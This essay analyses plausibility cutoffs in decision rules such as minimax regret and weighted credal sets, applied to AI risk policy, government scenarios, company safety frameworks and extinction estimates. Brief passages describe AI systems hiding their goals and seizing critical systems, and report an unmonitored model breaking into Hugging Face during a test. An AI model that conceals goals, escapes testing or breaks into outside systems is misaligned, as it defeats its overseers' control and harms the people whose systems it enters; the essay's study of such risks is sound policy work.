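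This deals well with many far-fetched scenarios. Under minimax regret, adding the abuse of emergency powers to the list (with losses of 80 for Heavy and 20 for Moderate) changed the choice from Heavy to Moderate. Under robust decision making, the analyst can keep that scenario and report how probable it would have to be to change the choice. If the government puts C at 40 per cent and therefore prefers Heavy, abuse would need a probability of 4 to 5 per cent to make Moderate better. Ministers can then argue about whether abuse is that likely, which is more useful than arguing about whether the scenario is "plausible".

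As the critics say, somebody still makes a probability judgment, but it comes after the analysis has shown which probabilities matter and how precise they need to be, and the people responsible for the decision can make it openly. The judgment becomes hard again when the stakes are enormous. If the abuse would cost Heavy 80,000 points instead of 80, a probability of about one in 25,000 would change the choice, and few people can say whether a political disaster is more or less likely than that.

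### Whether robust satisficing stands up

Lempert and colleagues have said that their method doesn't determine the best strategy, but they have also recommended robust satisficing, the search for an option that does well enough in many futures. Mogensen and Thorstad examine it as a possible rival to minimax regret. They think its main attraction is that it avoids a weakness of rules that depend only on extreme cases. Suppose two tax policies do almost equally well when markets work perfectly and almost equally badly when they fail completely, but one does much better in between. Such a rule may select the other policy because of a tiny advantage at one extreme, whereas robust satisficing would also count the cases in between.

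Counting how many futures, or how many probability distributions, favour an option requires a measure over them, and this measure may be the hidden probability that Mogensen and Thorstad suspect. If a planner is half confident that C has a 10 per cent chance and half confident that it has a 30 per cent chance, the two average to a single probability of 20 per cent. Robust satisficing would then depend on the exact probabilities it was meant to replace.

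Mogensen and Thorstad offer planners who count distributions a reply to the charge that they implicitly rely on probabilities. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, the whole credal set is the right response and no member is the correct one. A measure of how many members favor an option is then not a probability that one of them is right. This reply is weak, because writers on robust decision making often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that a correct distribution exists. It also isn't available to planners who count futures, as they usually do. Exactly one future will happen, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge harder to answer in that case. An analyst could say that the futures are only tests, like the crash tests of a car, but passing more tests is a reason to choose an option only if the tests reflect what might happen.

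They are more positive about looking for acceptable results instead of the best ones, and they defend this approach by comparing it with voting. Imagine that each distribution in the credal set votes for a climate policy. If 60 per cent prefer a mixture of tax and subsidy and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone, the mixture wins. If someone then offers two versions of the mixture and each gets 30 per cent, the tax wins, although no voter has changed their mind. Approval voting, in which voters support every option they find acceptable, avoids this problem.

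It does so only if the standard of acceptability stays fixed when the list of options changes. Researchers who use robust decision making often count a result as acceptable if its regret is low, and regret depends on the other options. Suppose the government accepts any regret up to 12. Heavy is then the only option that passes in all three of the original scenarios. If someone proposes subsidising faster AI development, Heavy's regret in A rises to 22 and it passes in only two, as Light does. With a fixed limit of 12 on losses, Heavy would pass in all three either way. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed limit. They also think it suits catastrophes better, since a climate that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it.

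The government would still have to choose the limit. If it accepted only losses up to 5, Moderate would pass in A and B, Light only in A, and Heavy nowhere. With the same table of losses, a limit of 5 selects Moderate and a limit of 12 selects Heavy. Evidence can't yet show whether robust satisficing leads to better long-term policies, because the policies are too recent to have long-term results. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the norm deserves more work, and add that approval voting may not be the best voting rule to imitate. A government can use the map of probabilities, which is the sounder part of the method, without adopting the norm.

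### The initial ranges

Both the map and the count depend on the futures the analysts put into the computer. Robalino and Lempert used theory and data to set a plausible range for each input. They assumed, for instance, that the elasticity of economic growth with respect to the cost of energy (how strongly growth responds to energy prices) lies between 0 and 0.1. They also allowed no technology to spread faster than the fastest on record. Requiring the model to reproduce the past fifty years is close to Manski's kind of exclusion. But the limit on how fast technologies spread is an ordinary plausibility cutoff, and it means that none of the 1,611 futures includes a technology that breaks the record.

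The researchers tested their conclusions against parts of the model they had set aside. They used a search program to look for additional futures that would reverse the recommendation, and it found none. This check is valuable, and minimax regret doesn't include one like it. But the program searched only within the ranges it was given, so it couldn't detect that a range was too narrow.

How much this matters depends on what the analysts do with the results. If they count successes, the width of a range affects how often a policy appears to succeed. Suppose a policy works whenever the growth figure is below 0.05. It succeeds in half of an evenly spaced set of futures between 0 and 0.1, but in only a quarter if the analysts extend the range to 0.2. If they instead report the conditions under which the policy fails, extending the range doesn't change the finding that it fails above 0.05. They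 can therefore set wide limits and let readers decide how much of the range to take seriously. A government could then include C even if half its advisers thought it absurd, but somebody would still have to think of C and build a model in which it could happen.

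## Problems with a sharp line, and weights as an alternative

An analysis with a fixed list treats every scenario as either in or out, however wide its ranges are. Suppose the government keeps any scenario that its advisers think has at least a 3 per cent chance. If they put C at 3.1 per cent, it stays on the list and minimax regret selects Heavy. If they then read a reassuring report and lower their estimate only slightly, to 2.9 per cent, C drops out, Moderate's largest regret falls from 20 to 3, and the rule selects Moderate.

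Every method of choosing between options has to switch from one to another at some point. With expected loss, the switch comes at the break-even probability, where the two options are equally good, so advisers who are slightly wrong there lose almost nothing. A ceiling on C's probability also works gradually. As the ceiling rises, Moderate's worst expected regret increases until it equals Heavy's. A 3 per cent cutoff on the scenario list instead makes the switch when C has a 3 per cent chance, where Heavy's expected loss is about 7 to 8 points higher than Moderate's.

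### Splitting a scenario until it disappears

The result also depends on how finely the advisers describe the future. Suppose they give C a 4 per cent chance, so it stays on the list and the rule selects Heavy. They then split C into two scenarios, one in which the catastrophe begins with an accident and one in which it begins with a deliberate attack, and give each a 2 per cent chance. Both fall below the line, so the rule selects Moderate, even though the advisers still think the catastrophe has a 4 per cent chance overall.

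Philosophers know this problem from a debate about ignoring very small probabilities, which goes back to an eighteenth-century puzzle. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite, but few people would pay much to play. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recounts that Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and that the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version of this in 2019. According to Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, someone who ignores chances below one in a million trillion trillion counts only the first 99 tosses and values the game at $99.

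In the simplest version of a cutoff, which Nicholas Smith described in 2014, the decision maker removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls ignoring improbable possibilities "inescapably partition-sensitive", because people will act differently depending on how someone divides the world into possibilities.

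Pruss (2022) gives an extreme case of this, a game in which the player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number, say two million. The player can lose at most one dollar and wins about a million on average. But each result has a chance of less than one in two million, so a player who ignores anything below one in a million ignores every result. Pruss also discusses ignoring outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold, and objects that this doesn't settle which outcomes to ignore first.

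One repair is tail discounting, one of several versions of discounting that Kosonen (2022) examines in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. The analyst ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the ends of the ranking if their total probability is small enough. Moderate has a 4 per cent chance of losing 30 points however many causes the advisers list, so the analyst still counts the catastrophe. If the attack were ten times as bad as the accident, its 2 per cent would lie in the ignored tail. As Rethink Priorities describes the method, the analyst would then count the attack as no worse than the accident. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, tail discounting probably wouldn't ignore even a tiny chance of human extinction in the near term, as long as both better and worse outcomes were likely enough.

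Tail discounting solves the splitting problem but keeps the jump, since a catastrophe with a total chance of 2.9 per cent is still ignored. The analyst also needs probabilities for all the outcomes, which planners who choose minimax regret usually don't have.

### Differences the analyst can no longer see

Once C is off the list, the government can't distinguish a policy that would make the catastrophe slightly worse from one that would make it much worse. Suppose there are two versions of Moderate, identical in A and B, with losses in C of 30 and 3,000. With C deleted, minimax regret ranks them equally. The analyst could break the tie by rejecting any option that is never better and sometimes worse than another. But if the version that loses 3,000 in C had a loss in A that was a tenth of a point smaller, there would be no tie, and minimax regret would rank that version higher.

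Small chances can also add up across decisions. In an example from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, which Rethink Priorities discusses, a killer asteroid is approaching and a billion people could each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion by making a moderate sacrifice. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody acts. Yet if each person launched a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting the asteroid, the billion missiles would have a 63 per cent chance of success. Similarly, a regulator who ignores a small chance of failure at each of thousands of dams may overlook a much larger chance that at least one will fail.

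Ignoring small probabilities also violates the standard principle of independence. If one prize is better than another, then a 2 per cent chance of the first should be better than a 2 per cent chance of the second, other things being equal. Someone who ignores chances below 3 per cent would treat the two as equally good. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that such violations expose people to series of trades that guarantee a loss. Sims had raised the same danger about worst-case rules.

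Monton's defence is that people live only once. Someone who gives up a lot for a tiny chance of a huge gain will probably get nothing back, because they can't repeat the gamble often enough for the gains to make up for the losses. A government will also go through the arrival of advanced AI only once. But it faces many other risks, and if it ignores fifty independent catastrophes that each have a 2 per cent chance of happening, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them will happen.

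Rethink Priorities defends a threshold with an argument that fits C better than a lottery. The small chances in a lottery are known exactly, whereas a probability for C reflects uncertainty about which model of the world is right, and the evidence may be too coarse to distinguish one in a million from one in ten million. The threshold then belongs where the evidence stops supporting such distinctions, so its position isn't arbitrary. This argument is reasonable for probabilities that small, but it would support a 3 per cent line only if the advisers couldn't tell 3 per cent from zero. In that case, they probably couldn't tell it from 6 per cent either, and if C were ten times as bad, a 6 per cent chance would be enough to make Heavy the better choice under expected loss.

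### Scenarios that can't come back

Suppose the advisers put C at 2 per cent and delete it, then later find evidence that is a thousand times more likely if C is coming than if A or B is. If they had kept their original estimate, it would rise to 95 per cent. But if they set the probability to zero when they deleted C, it stays at zero, because updating multiplies the old probability. An analyst who works only with a list has a similar problem, since they can remove scenarios that the evidence contradicts, but minimax regret has no procedure for adding one.

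Smith avoided this problem by "treating the probabilities as zero for purposes of making the decision at hand". The decision maker keeps the real estimate and can use it next time. A government could keep a reserve list of rejected scenarios and review it whenever important evidence arrives. Someone would then have to keep judging how likely those scenarios were, including those the government had rejected to avoid arguing about their probability.

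### Dropping the distributions that fit worst

Credal sets have almost the opposite problem, because a very wide one may never narrow. Ordinary updating removes only the distributions that gave the evidence zero probability. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, propose also removing the distributions that fit the data badly. The decision maker finds the theory that gave the observed data the highest probability, and drops any theory that gave the data less than a fraction α of that probability.

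Suppose the government admits every distribution over A, B and C, and receives the reassuring evidence from the earlier example, which is ten times less likely if C is coming. If α is 0.5, the government drops every distribution that gave C more than a 56 per cent chance. After updating, the remaining distributions give C at most an 11 per cent chance, and minimax expected regret selects Moderate. If α is 0.1, even a distribution that gave C a probability of 1 survives, and the rule still selects Heavy. The choice changes when α is about 0.17, and the evidence doesn't determine which α to use.

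Epstein and Schneider repeat the test on the whole record each time new data arrive, so a rejected theory can return. Suppose the next piece of evidence is ten times more likely if C is coming. The two pieces cancel out, every theory again fits equally well, and the ceiling returns to 100 per cent. If the government had discarded the theories for good, the ceiling would have risen only to 56 per cent. Testing the whole record also deals with two of Vallinder's worries about such rules. The order of the evidence doesn't matter, and the set can't end up empty because the best-fitting theory always passes. But a theory that was missing from the initial set can't enter it.

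More data can also widen the range. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, someone draws a ball each period from a new urn of five black and white balls. A coin toss at the start decides the colour of one ball, which is the same in every urn. A different official chooses the other four each time, including at least one of each colour. After five draws, three of them black, a decision maker with an α of 0.1 puts the chance that the constant ball is black between 40 and 80 per cent. If α is 0.001, the range is wider after twenty draws than after five, because a longer record allows more possible explanations of what the officials did.

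In *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* (2022), Seamus Bradley argues that a similar change to the updating rule lets credal sets learn, though the new rule meets only a weaker standard of coherence. The change also removes a jump that ordinary updating can cause in the lowest probability. In *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, Cattaneo gives an example in which seven of nine experiments reportedly succeed, and the members of the credal set imply different expected rates of success. The lowest probability of success in the tenth experiment is 70 per cent if the reports are always right, but zero if there is any chance of a mistaken report, even one in a billion. The zero arises because some members initially put almost all their probability on the experiments always failing, which is compatible with the reports if all seven successes could be mistakes. If the analyst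 drops the members whose fit is less than a hundredth as good as the best, the lowest probability stays between 70 and 73 per cent for error rates up to 10 per cent.

Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, think this rule discards too many theories too soon. With an α of 0.75, someone who sees a coin land heads once concludes that it isn't fair, because the theory that it always lands heads fits the result twice as well. Lowering α doesn't solve the problem in general. If ticket 402,117 wins a lottery with a million tickets, the theory that somebody rigged the draw for that ticket fits the result a million times better than the theory that the draw was fair. Keeping the fair draw in the set would require an α of one in a million or less.

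Peden and colleagues also report that learning can stall. In their model, someone who starts with no idea about a coin puts the chance of heads between 75 and 100 per cent after one head, and still does after 200 heads in a row. This result depends on applying the cut to the forecast for the next toss. If the analyst instead tested every possible bias against the whole record, 200 heads would rule out any bias below 99.86 per cent. In a simulated betting game with 1,000 rounds, the player who used the cut did no better than one who updated a credal set in the ordinary way. When the coin was heavily biased, both did worse than a player with a single prior.

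### Weighting distributions instead of dropping them

Halpern and Leung complain that a credal set still puts "a sharp boundary" between possible and impossible distributions, and that α is a somewhat arbitrary number. They keep every distribution and give each a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one distribution at 1. The analyst multiplies each distribution's expected regret by its weight before looking for the largest. If w(p) is the weight of distribution p, then

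weighted worst regret of c = max w(p) Σ p(s) R(c, s), where the sum runs over the scenarios and the maximum over all p in the set.

The rule selects the option with the smallest result. If every weight is 1, the rule is the same as minimax expected regret. Giving a distribution a weight of zero has the same effect as dropping it.

The government's three earlier estimates for C were 5 per cent from the forecasting group, 20 per cent from the survey and 60 per cent from the untested argument. Suppose each estimate splits the remaining probability equally between A and B, and the advisers give the three estimates weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 respectively.

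| Estimate for C | Weight | Moderate's expected regret | Moderate, weighted | Heavy's expected regret | Heavy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The largest weighted regret is 15.4 for Light, 6.3 for Moderate and 9.5 for Heavy, so the rule selects Moderate. With all the weights at 1, it would select Heavy. The choice switches when the weight of the untested argument is about 0.75. Moderate and Heavy have the same score at that point, so a small disagreement about the weight makes little difference. Splitting C into an accident and an attack doesn't change the scores, because each estimate's probability for C is divided between the two and their contributions to expected regret add up to the same total.

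An entropy penalty also avoids a sharp line, but it grades distributions by their distance from a baseline, while weights can reflect other things, such as a forecaster's record. The size of the losses still matters with weights. If C were ten times as bad, the forecasting group's 5 per cent estimate alone would give Moderate a weighted regret of 11.4, and the rule would select Heavy whatever weights the other two estimates had.

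Halpern and Leung update the weights according to how well each distribution predicted the evidence. In their cupcake example, the robot starts with a weight of 1 on each of two hypotheses, that one cupcake is broken and that ten are. Carrying on has a regret of 10,000 if ten are broken, going back has a regret of 10,000 if only one is, and checking has a regret of 4,999 either way, so the robot checks. A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this was 90 per cent if one is broken and about 35 per cent if ten are, so the weight of the second hypothesis falls to about 0.39. The weighted regret of carrying on drops to about 3,900, which is less than that of checking, so the robot carries on.

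Learning that the first 100 cupcakes are intact would have no effect on an unweighted set, because this is possible whether one cupcake is broken or ten are. The same would be true if the first 990 were intact. With weights, a hypothesis can lose almost all its influence and later regain it if new evidence favours that hypothesis.

Halpern and Leung warn that this way of updating is appropriate only if the same stable process generates all the observations. The robot's cupcakes meet that condition. For C, the government has no series of transitions to advanced AI from which to calculate the weights, so its advisers have to supply them.

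### Wider sets for higher stakes

In the confidence approach that the economist and philosopher Brian Hill set out in papers in 2013 and 2019, the stakes determine how much doubt the decision maker takes into account. The decision maker has a series of credal sets, each inside the next. The narrowest set reflects even tentative opinions, while the widest reflects only those in which the decision maker is most confident. When the stakes are higher, the decision maker must use a wider set. These sets can be combined with various decision rules, including minimax expected regret.

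Suppose the government tentatively believes that C has at most a 4 per cent chance, and is very confident that the chance is at most 40 per cent. With the original losses, both ceilings lead to Moderate. If C is ten times as bad, the 4 per cent ceiling still leads to Moderate, but the 40 per cent ceiling leads to Heavy. Under Hill's approach, the government would not rely on a tentative belief when so much is at stake, so it would choose Heavy.

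An analyst who follows Hill therefore doesn't need one threshold for every decision. The sets can also express an order of confidence without numerical weights. But someone has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires, which Hill treats as a matter of how cautious the decision maker wants to be. Someone also has to measure the stakes. If the stakes are measured by the worst imaginable loss, anyone who describes a worse catastrophe can force the government to use a wider set, even if nobody believes the description. And if there are only two sets, the ceiling still jumps from 4 to 40 per cent when the stakes pass some level, so a smooth change requires a continuous series of sets.

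### Whether the weights are probabilities

A critic could say that a weight is just the probability that a distribution is correct. Halpern and Leung accept that weights can be viewed this way when there are finitely many distributions. Dividing the advisers' weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 by their total of 2.3 gives probabilities of 43, 35 and 22 per cent. Evidence also changes weights in the same proportions as it would change probabilities.

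Unlike probabilities, weights don't have to add up to 1, which matters when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Someone who knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between one third and two thirds can give every value in that range a weight of 1. A uniform probability distribution would give each exact value a probability of zero. Halpern (2013), in *Weighted regret-based likelihood*, points out that weights can instead be read as degrees of possibility, as in possibility theory, which is related to Shackle's potential surprise.

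The larger difference is how the rule uses the weights. Probabilities over distributions average out to a single distribution, which the decision maker could have used from the start. If the three estimates for C are equally probable, they average 28.3 per cent, just below the break-even probability of 29.8 per cent, so Moderate has the lower expected loss. Giving each estimate a weight of 1 instead leads to Heavy, because the rule uses only each policy's largest weighted regret, so the low estimates don't offset the high one. Halpern concludes that no single distribution can replace a weighted set.

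This shows that the weighted rule isn't equivalent to minimising expected loss, but the weights still rank hypotheses by credibility. When the weights come from data, they measure how well each hypothesis predicted what happened, and the only judgments needed are the choice of hypotheses and initial weights. When they don't, Halpern says they can be viewed as subjective, just like probabilities. An adviser who wants Moderate would have to argue that the untested argument for a 60 per cent chance deserves less than about three quarters of the weight of the forecasting group's estimate. The adviser can judge how seriously to take that argument without settling on a probability for C.

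## Plausibility cutoffs in AI risk analysis

Governments and AI companies already decide which AI futures to plan for, but without using minimax regret. No published study appears to rank policies on AI risk by minimax regret with an explicit plausibility cutoff. Dominitz and Manski come closest, but they apply the rule to forecasting with missing data and to choosing medical treatments. A ministry that wanted to apply the rule to AI risk would have to take its scenarios from documents written for other purposes.

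### Official scenarios for 2030

In June 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which sets out five scenarios for departments to test their policies against. The report calls the scenarios plausible but says that estimating their likelihood is outside its scope. The method dates from a 2023 exercise involving more than 70 experts. The team chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and set two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. Of the 32 possible combinations, the team removed the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

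Eight combinations therefore passed the plausibility test and still dropped out. Dropping them does little harm in a workshop, where people can't discuss 13 futures properly. But in a minimax regret analysis, any of the eight could have changed the recommendation.

GO-Science also made judgments of likelihood without calling them that. It renamed its 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" because AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". To balance risks and opportunities, it added a scenario in which AI brings an economic boom and most people keep their jobs. The earlier set, in the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, had deliberately left out largely benign futures. Both sets leave out new British government policies so that departments can use the scenarios to test policies. The 2026 scenarios can overlap, so nobody could give them probabilities that add up to 1 without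 redrawing them first.

The scenario closest to C is Take-Off, in which AI systems outperform experts at almost everything, hide their goals and control critical systems. They could cause severe harm, but the scenario ends before they do, so a ministry would have to extend it to estimate the losses in C. GO-Science accepts elsewhere that AI could cause existential harm if governments don't intervene. For unlikely, high-impact events, it recommends a separate exercise in which officials imagine shocks and ask how each would disrupt a policy.

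The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a looser test. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for the OECD, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They interviewed nine technical experts, and a larger OECD group reviewed the scenarios. They keep all four, along with variants extending to superintelligence, because the evidence is "insufficient to discount" any of them. This resembles Manski's approach of excluding only what knowledge rules out. However, the four scenarios describe what AI can do, not what harm it causes, so they don't distinguish B from C.

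The project had planned to assess "the relative likelihood of each scenario", according to an OECD summary of a 2025 meeting (OECD, 2025). The finished paper assigns no probabilities because the future of AI is too uncertain. But when Hobbs and colleagues asked the experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios. An analyst could turn these answers into a ranking of the kind Anderson and Zachary use, with each extreme scenario no more likely than its neighbour, although Hobbs and colleagues don't do so.

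The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by an international group of experts, adopts the OECD's four scenarios and finds little agreement on which is most likely. It does report a pilot study of something close to acceleration, in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records. If C could happen only after such a jump, these figures would be ceilings on its probability. With either ceiling, minimax expected regret would select Moderate under the original losses and Heavy if C were ten times as bad, so the government could act without deciding which group was right.

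The OECD and GO-Science disagree about the slowest plausible future. In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues, using evidence up to October 2025, think AI could stay at about its level at that time until 2030. In GO-Science's slowest scenarios, AI is substantially more capable in 2030 than in 2026. When the health department adapted the GO-Science set, it kept only the three scenarios with highly capable AI, reasoning that its question was how to use and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist.

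In the example, this means deleting A, the slow future. Heavy would still be the minimax regret choice across B and C, but its largest regret would fall from 12 to 8, making expensive preparation look less wasteful. Deleting the catastrophe similarly makes cheap preparation look safe.

A cutoff can also leave one end of a range open. RAND (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, give 2030 to 2040 as a "plausible window" for AI that matches people at most economically useful mental work, and add that it could come earlier. This fairly summarizes the uncertainty, but a planner using minimax regret would need to know how much earlier, because the earliest date leaves the least time to prepare and could easily determine which plan they choose.

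### The threats that companies track

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test their models for. A threat that isn't on the list may get no test and no safeguard, so these lists also act as plausibility cutoffs. The table compares the versions that three companies used in 2025.

| Company | Which threats it lists | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Those that meet five criteria, the first of which is "plausible" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group, with a board committee overseeing them |
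| Anthropic | The "most likely and consequential" ones | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Those on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm | The company's own governance bodies |

None of the three frameworks sets a numerical probability as the threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires a risk to be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". A risk counts as plausible if someone can identify a causal chain from advanced AI to severe harm, so a very unlikely threat can qualify.

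The other criteria can exclude a threat that everyone considers likely. An ability that nobody knows how to measure is excluded, even if the mechanism is clear. That makes sense for a company deciding what to test, since it can't run a test that doesn't exist, but it would be a poor reason for a government to delete C.

Anthropic's wording explicitly refers to likelihood. Under the policy in force in 2025, the company also had to argue that it had not overlooked any threat carrying substantial risk. This standard is demanding because it requires an argument about what is missing from the list as well as what is on it. Google DeepMind's term, "foreseeable", has the ambiguity that Yost complained about in American environmental law.

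The companies reached different conclusions about manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks and said it would address the problem through other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Anyone who borrowed OpenAI's list of threats would have left out persuasion, even though OpenAI didn't call it implausible.

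OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to evaluating, at a later stage, how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place. The framework also has a second list, called research categories, for abilities that don't yet meet the five criteria but might contribute to severe harm. In 2025 these included undermining safeguards and working independently for long periods. This list works like the reserve list that a government could keep for rejected scenarios.

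On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Constantin (2026) gives two causes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The first is that a new model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical level for hacking. The second is that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

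OpenAI already tracked hacking and was studying how models might undermine safeguards, so its framework had not dismissed the danger. The failure came from a smaller judgment that this particular model didn't need watching. Such judgments can matter as much as the official list, and outsiders usually learn of them only after something has gone wrong.

OpenAI was still using the five criteria at least two weeks after the announcement. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, applied the framework and linked to the 2025 update when it placed Astra at the critical level. It is unclear whether the rewrite keeps the word "plausible". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to release.

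OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue certain advanced training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. This would be a deeper change, because the 2025 criteria required someone to show a path to harm before the company tracked a threat, whereas a safety case requires the company to argue that the risk is acceptable before it goes ahead. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. A safety case can still omit a danger that nobody thought of.

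### The European code

European law takes part of this choice away from companies. The EU's AI Act defines the systemic risks of general-purpose AI partly by their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". To help companies comply, the European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess all four, however implausible they find them. They must also look for other systemic risks, but they make the first judgment about those themselves.

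For each risk, the company writes scenarios and estimates the probability and severity of the harm, either in numbers or in words such as "unlikely". It also sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. This approach is closer to the American rule of 1978 than to its replacement, because the four dangers stay in the analysis and their likelihood affects only what the company does about them.

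OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, but it signed the code, so it still has to assess manipulation in Europe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it handles the systemic risks in the AI Act and the catastrophic risks in a California law. Legislators can therefore put a scenario back on a company's list without convincing the company that it is plausible.

The Commission listed loss of control before researchers had brought the evidence together. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that much earlier work consists of general arguments and speculative scenarios, with little systematic assessment of whether AI systems have the abilities and tendencies involved. For many tests of AI models, researchers report scores without relating them to the risk. The paper's definition of loss of control excludes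 cases where an AI system follows direct orders or acts on approval it presumes people would give, because these raise different safety problems. A planner who adopted this definition would leave out those cases for a reason unrelated to their likelihood.

### Estimates of extinction risk

Officials who agree to assess loss of control can still disagree widely about how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has put it below 0.01 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10 per cent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of September 2026. Estimates from surveys and forecasting panels fall in between.

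| Who | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% |

The first two rows come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over several months. Participants had to explain their forecasts and could earn money for persuading others, but the two groups hardly moved closer together. Exchanging arguments may therefore not be enough to produce an agreed cutoff.

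How much the disagreement matters depends on the losses. All three medians are far below C's break-even probability of about 30 per cent. If C were ten times as bad, its break-even probability would be about 4 per cent, which lies between the medians of the two tournament groups and that of the surveyed researchers. C might also be a smaller catastrophe than extinction, and its probability would then be higher than these medians.

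In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use such numbers at all. They consider three ways of arriving at a probability. Insurers count past cases, but no past events resemble human extinction by AI. Astronomers can work out the risk of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think putting a number on a guess makes it look more reliable than it is.

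Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that skill in ordinary forecasting carries over to rare catastrophes. A common way of scoring forecasts is to square the error. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.0001, and someone who said one in a million gets practically none. Telling the two forecasters apart would take hundreds of comparable questions with known outcomes, which nobody will ever have for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks.

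One reply is that a government doesn't need a reliable number, only enough confidence to say whether the true probability is above or below the break-even probability. This works well when the break-even probability is 30 per cent and badly when it is one in 10,000. Another reply is that a government still has to choose a policy even if it ignores the estimates. If it leaves C off the list because people disagree about it, minimax regret treats C as impossible, as Sims warned. A third reply is that forecasters can build a record on nearer questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2025 with its 2022 tournament. Participants who did better on the short-term questions didn't hold systematically different views about the long-term risk, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

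Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development that only an urgent threat could justify. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience, including better defences against cyberattacks and other misuse, over limits on who may build powerful AI.

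This advice also depends on a cutoff. A policy has to be worthwhile in futures without a catastrophe, and a large benefit in C can't make up for failing to be. Heavy costs much more than the alternatives in both A and B, so it fails regardless of its benefit in C, which has the same effect as deleting C. A critic could fairly say that Narayanan and Kapoor's test amounts to assuming that the probability of C is below about 30 per cent, although they decline to give a probability.

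They reasonably answer that resilience would help in C as well. If it cut Moderate's loss in C from 30 points to less than 22, Moderate's largest regret would be below Heavy's 12, and minimax regret would select Moderate even with C on the list. They also argue that restrictions could concentrate power and make society more fragile, as in the scenario where a government abuses its emergency powers. Both arguments concern the size of the losses, so neither requires a probability for C. But they require evidence that resilience would work against the catastrophe in question, and better cyber defences may do little against an AI system that already controls them.

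### How earlier screens have fared

Some cutoffs and forecasts are now old enough to check. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. A planner who dropped scenarios below 5 per cent would have excluded this one using the superforecasters' figure but kept it using the experts' figure.

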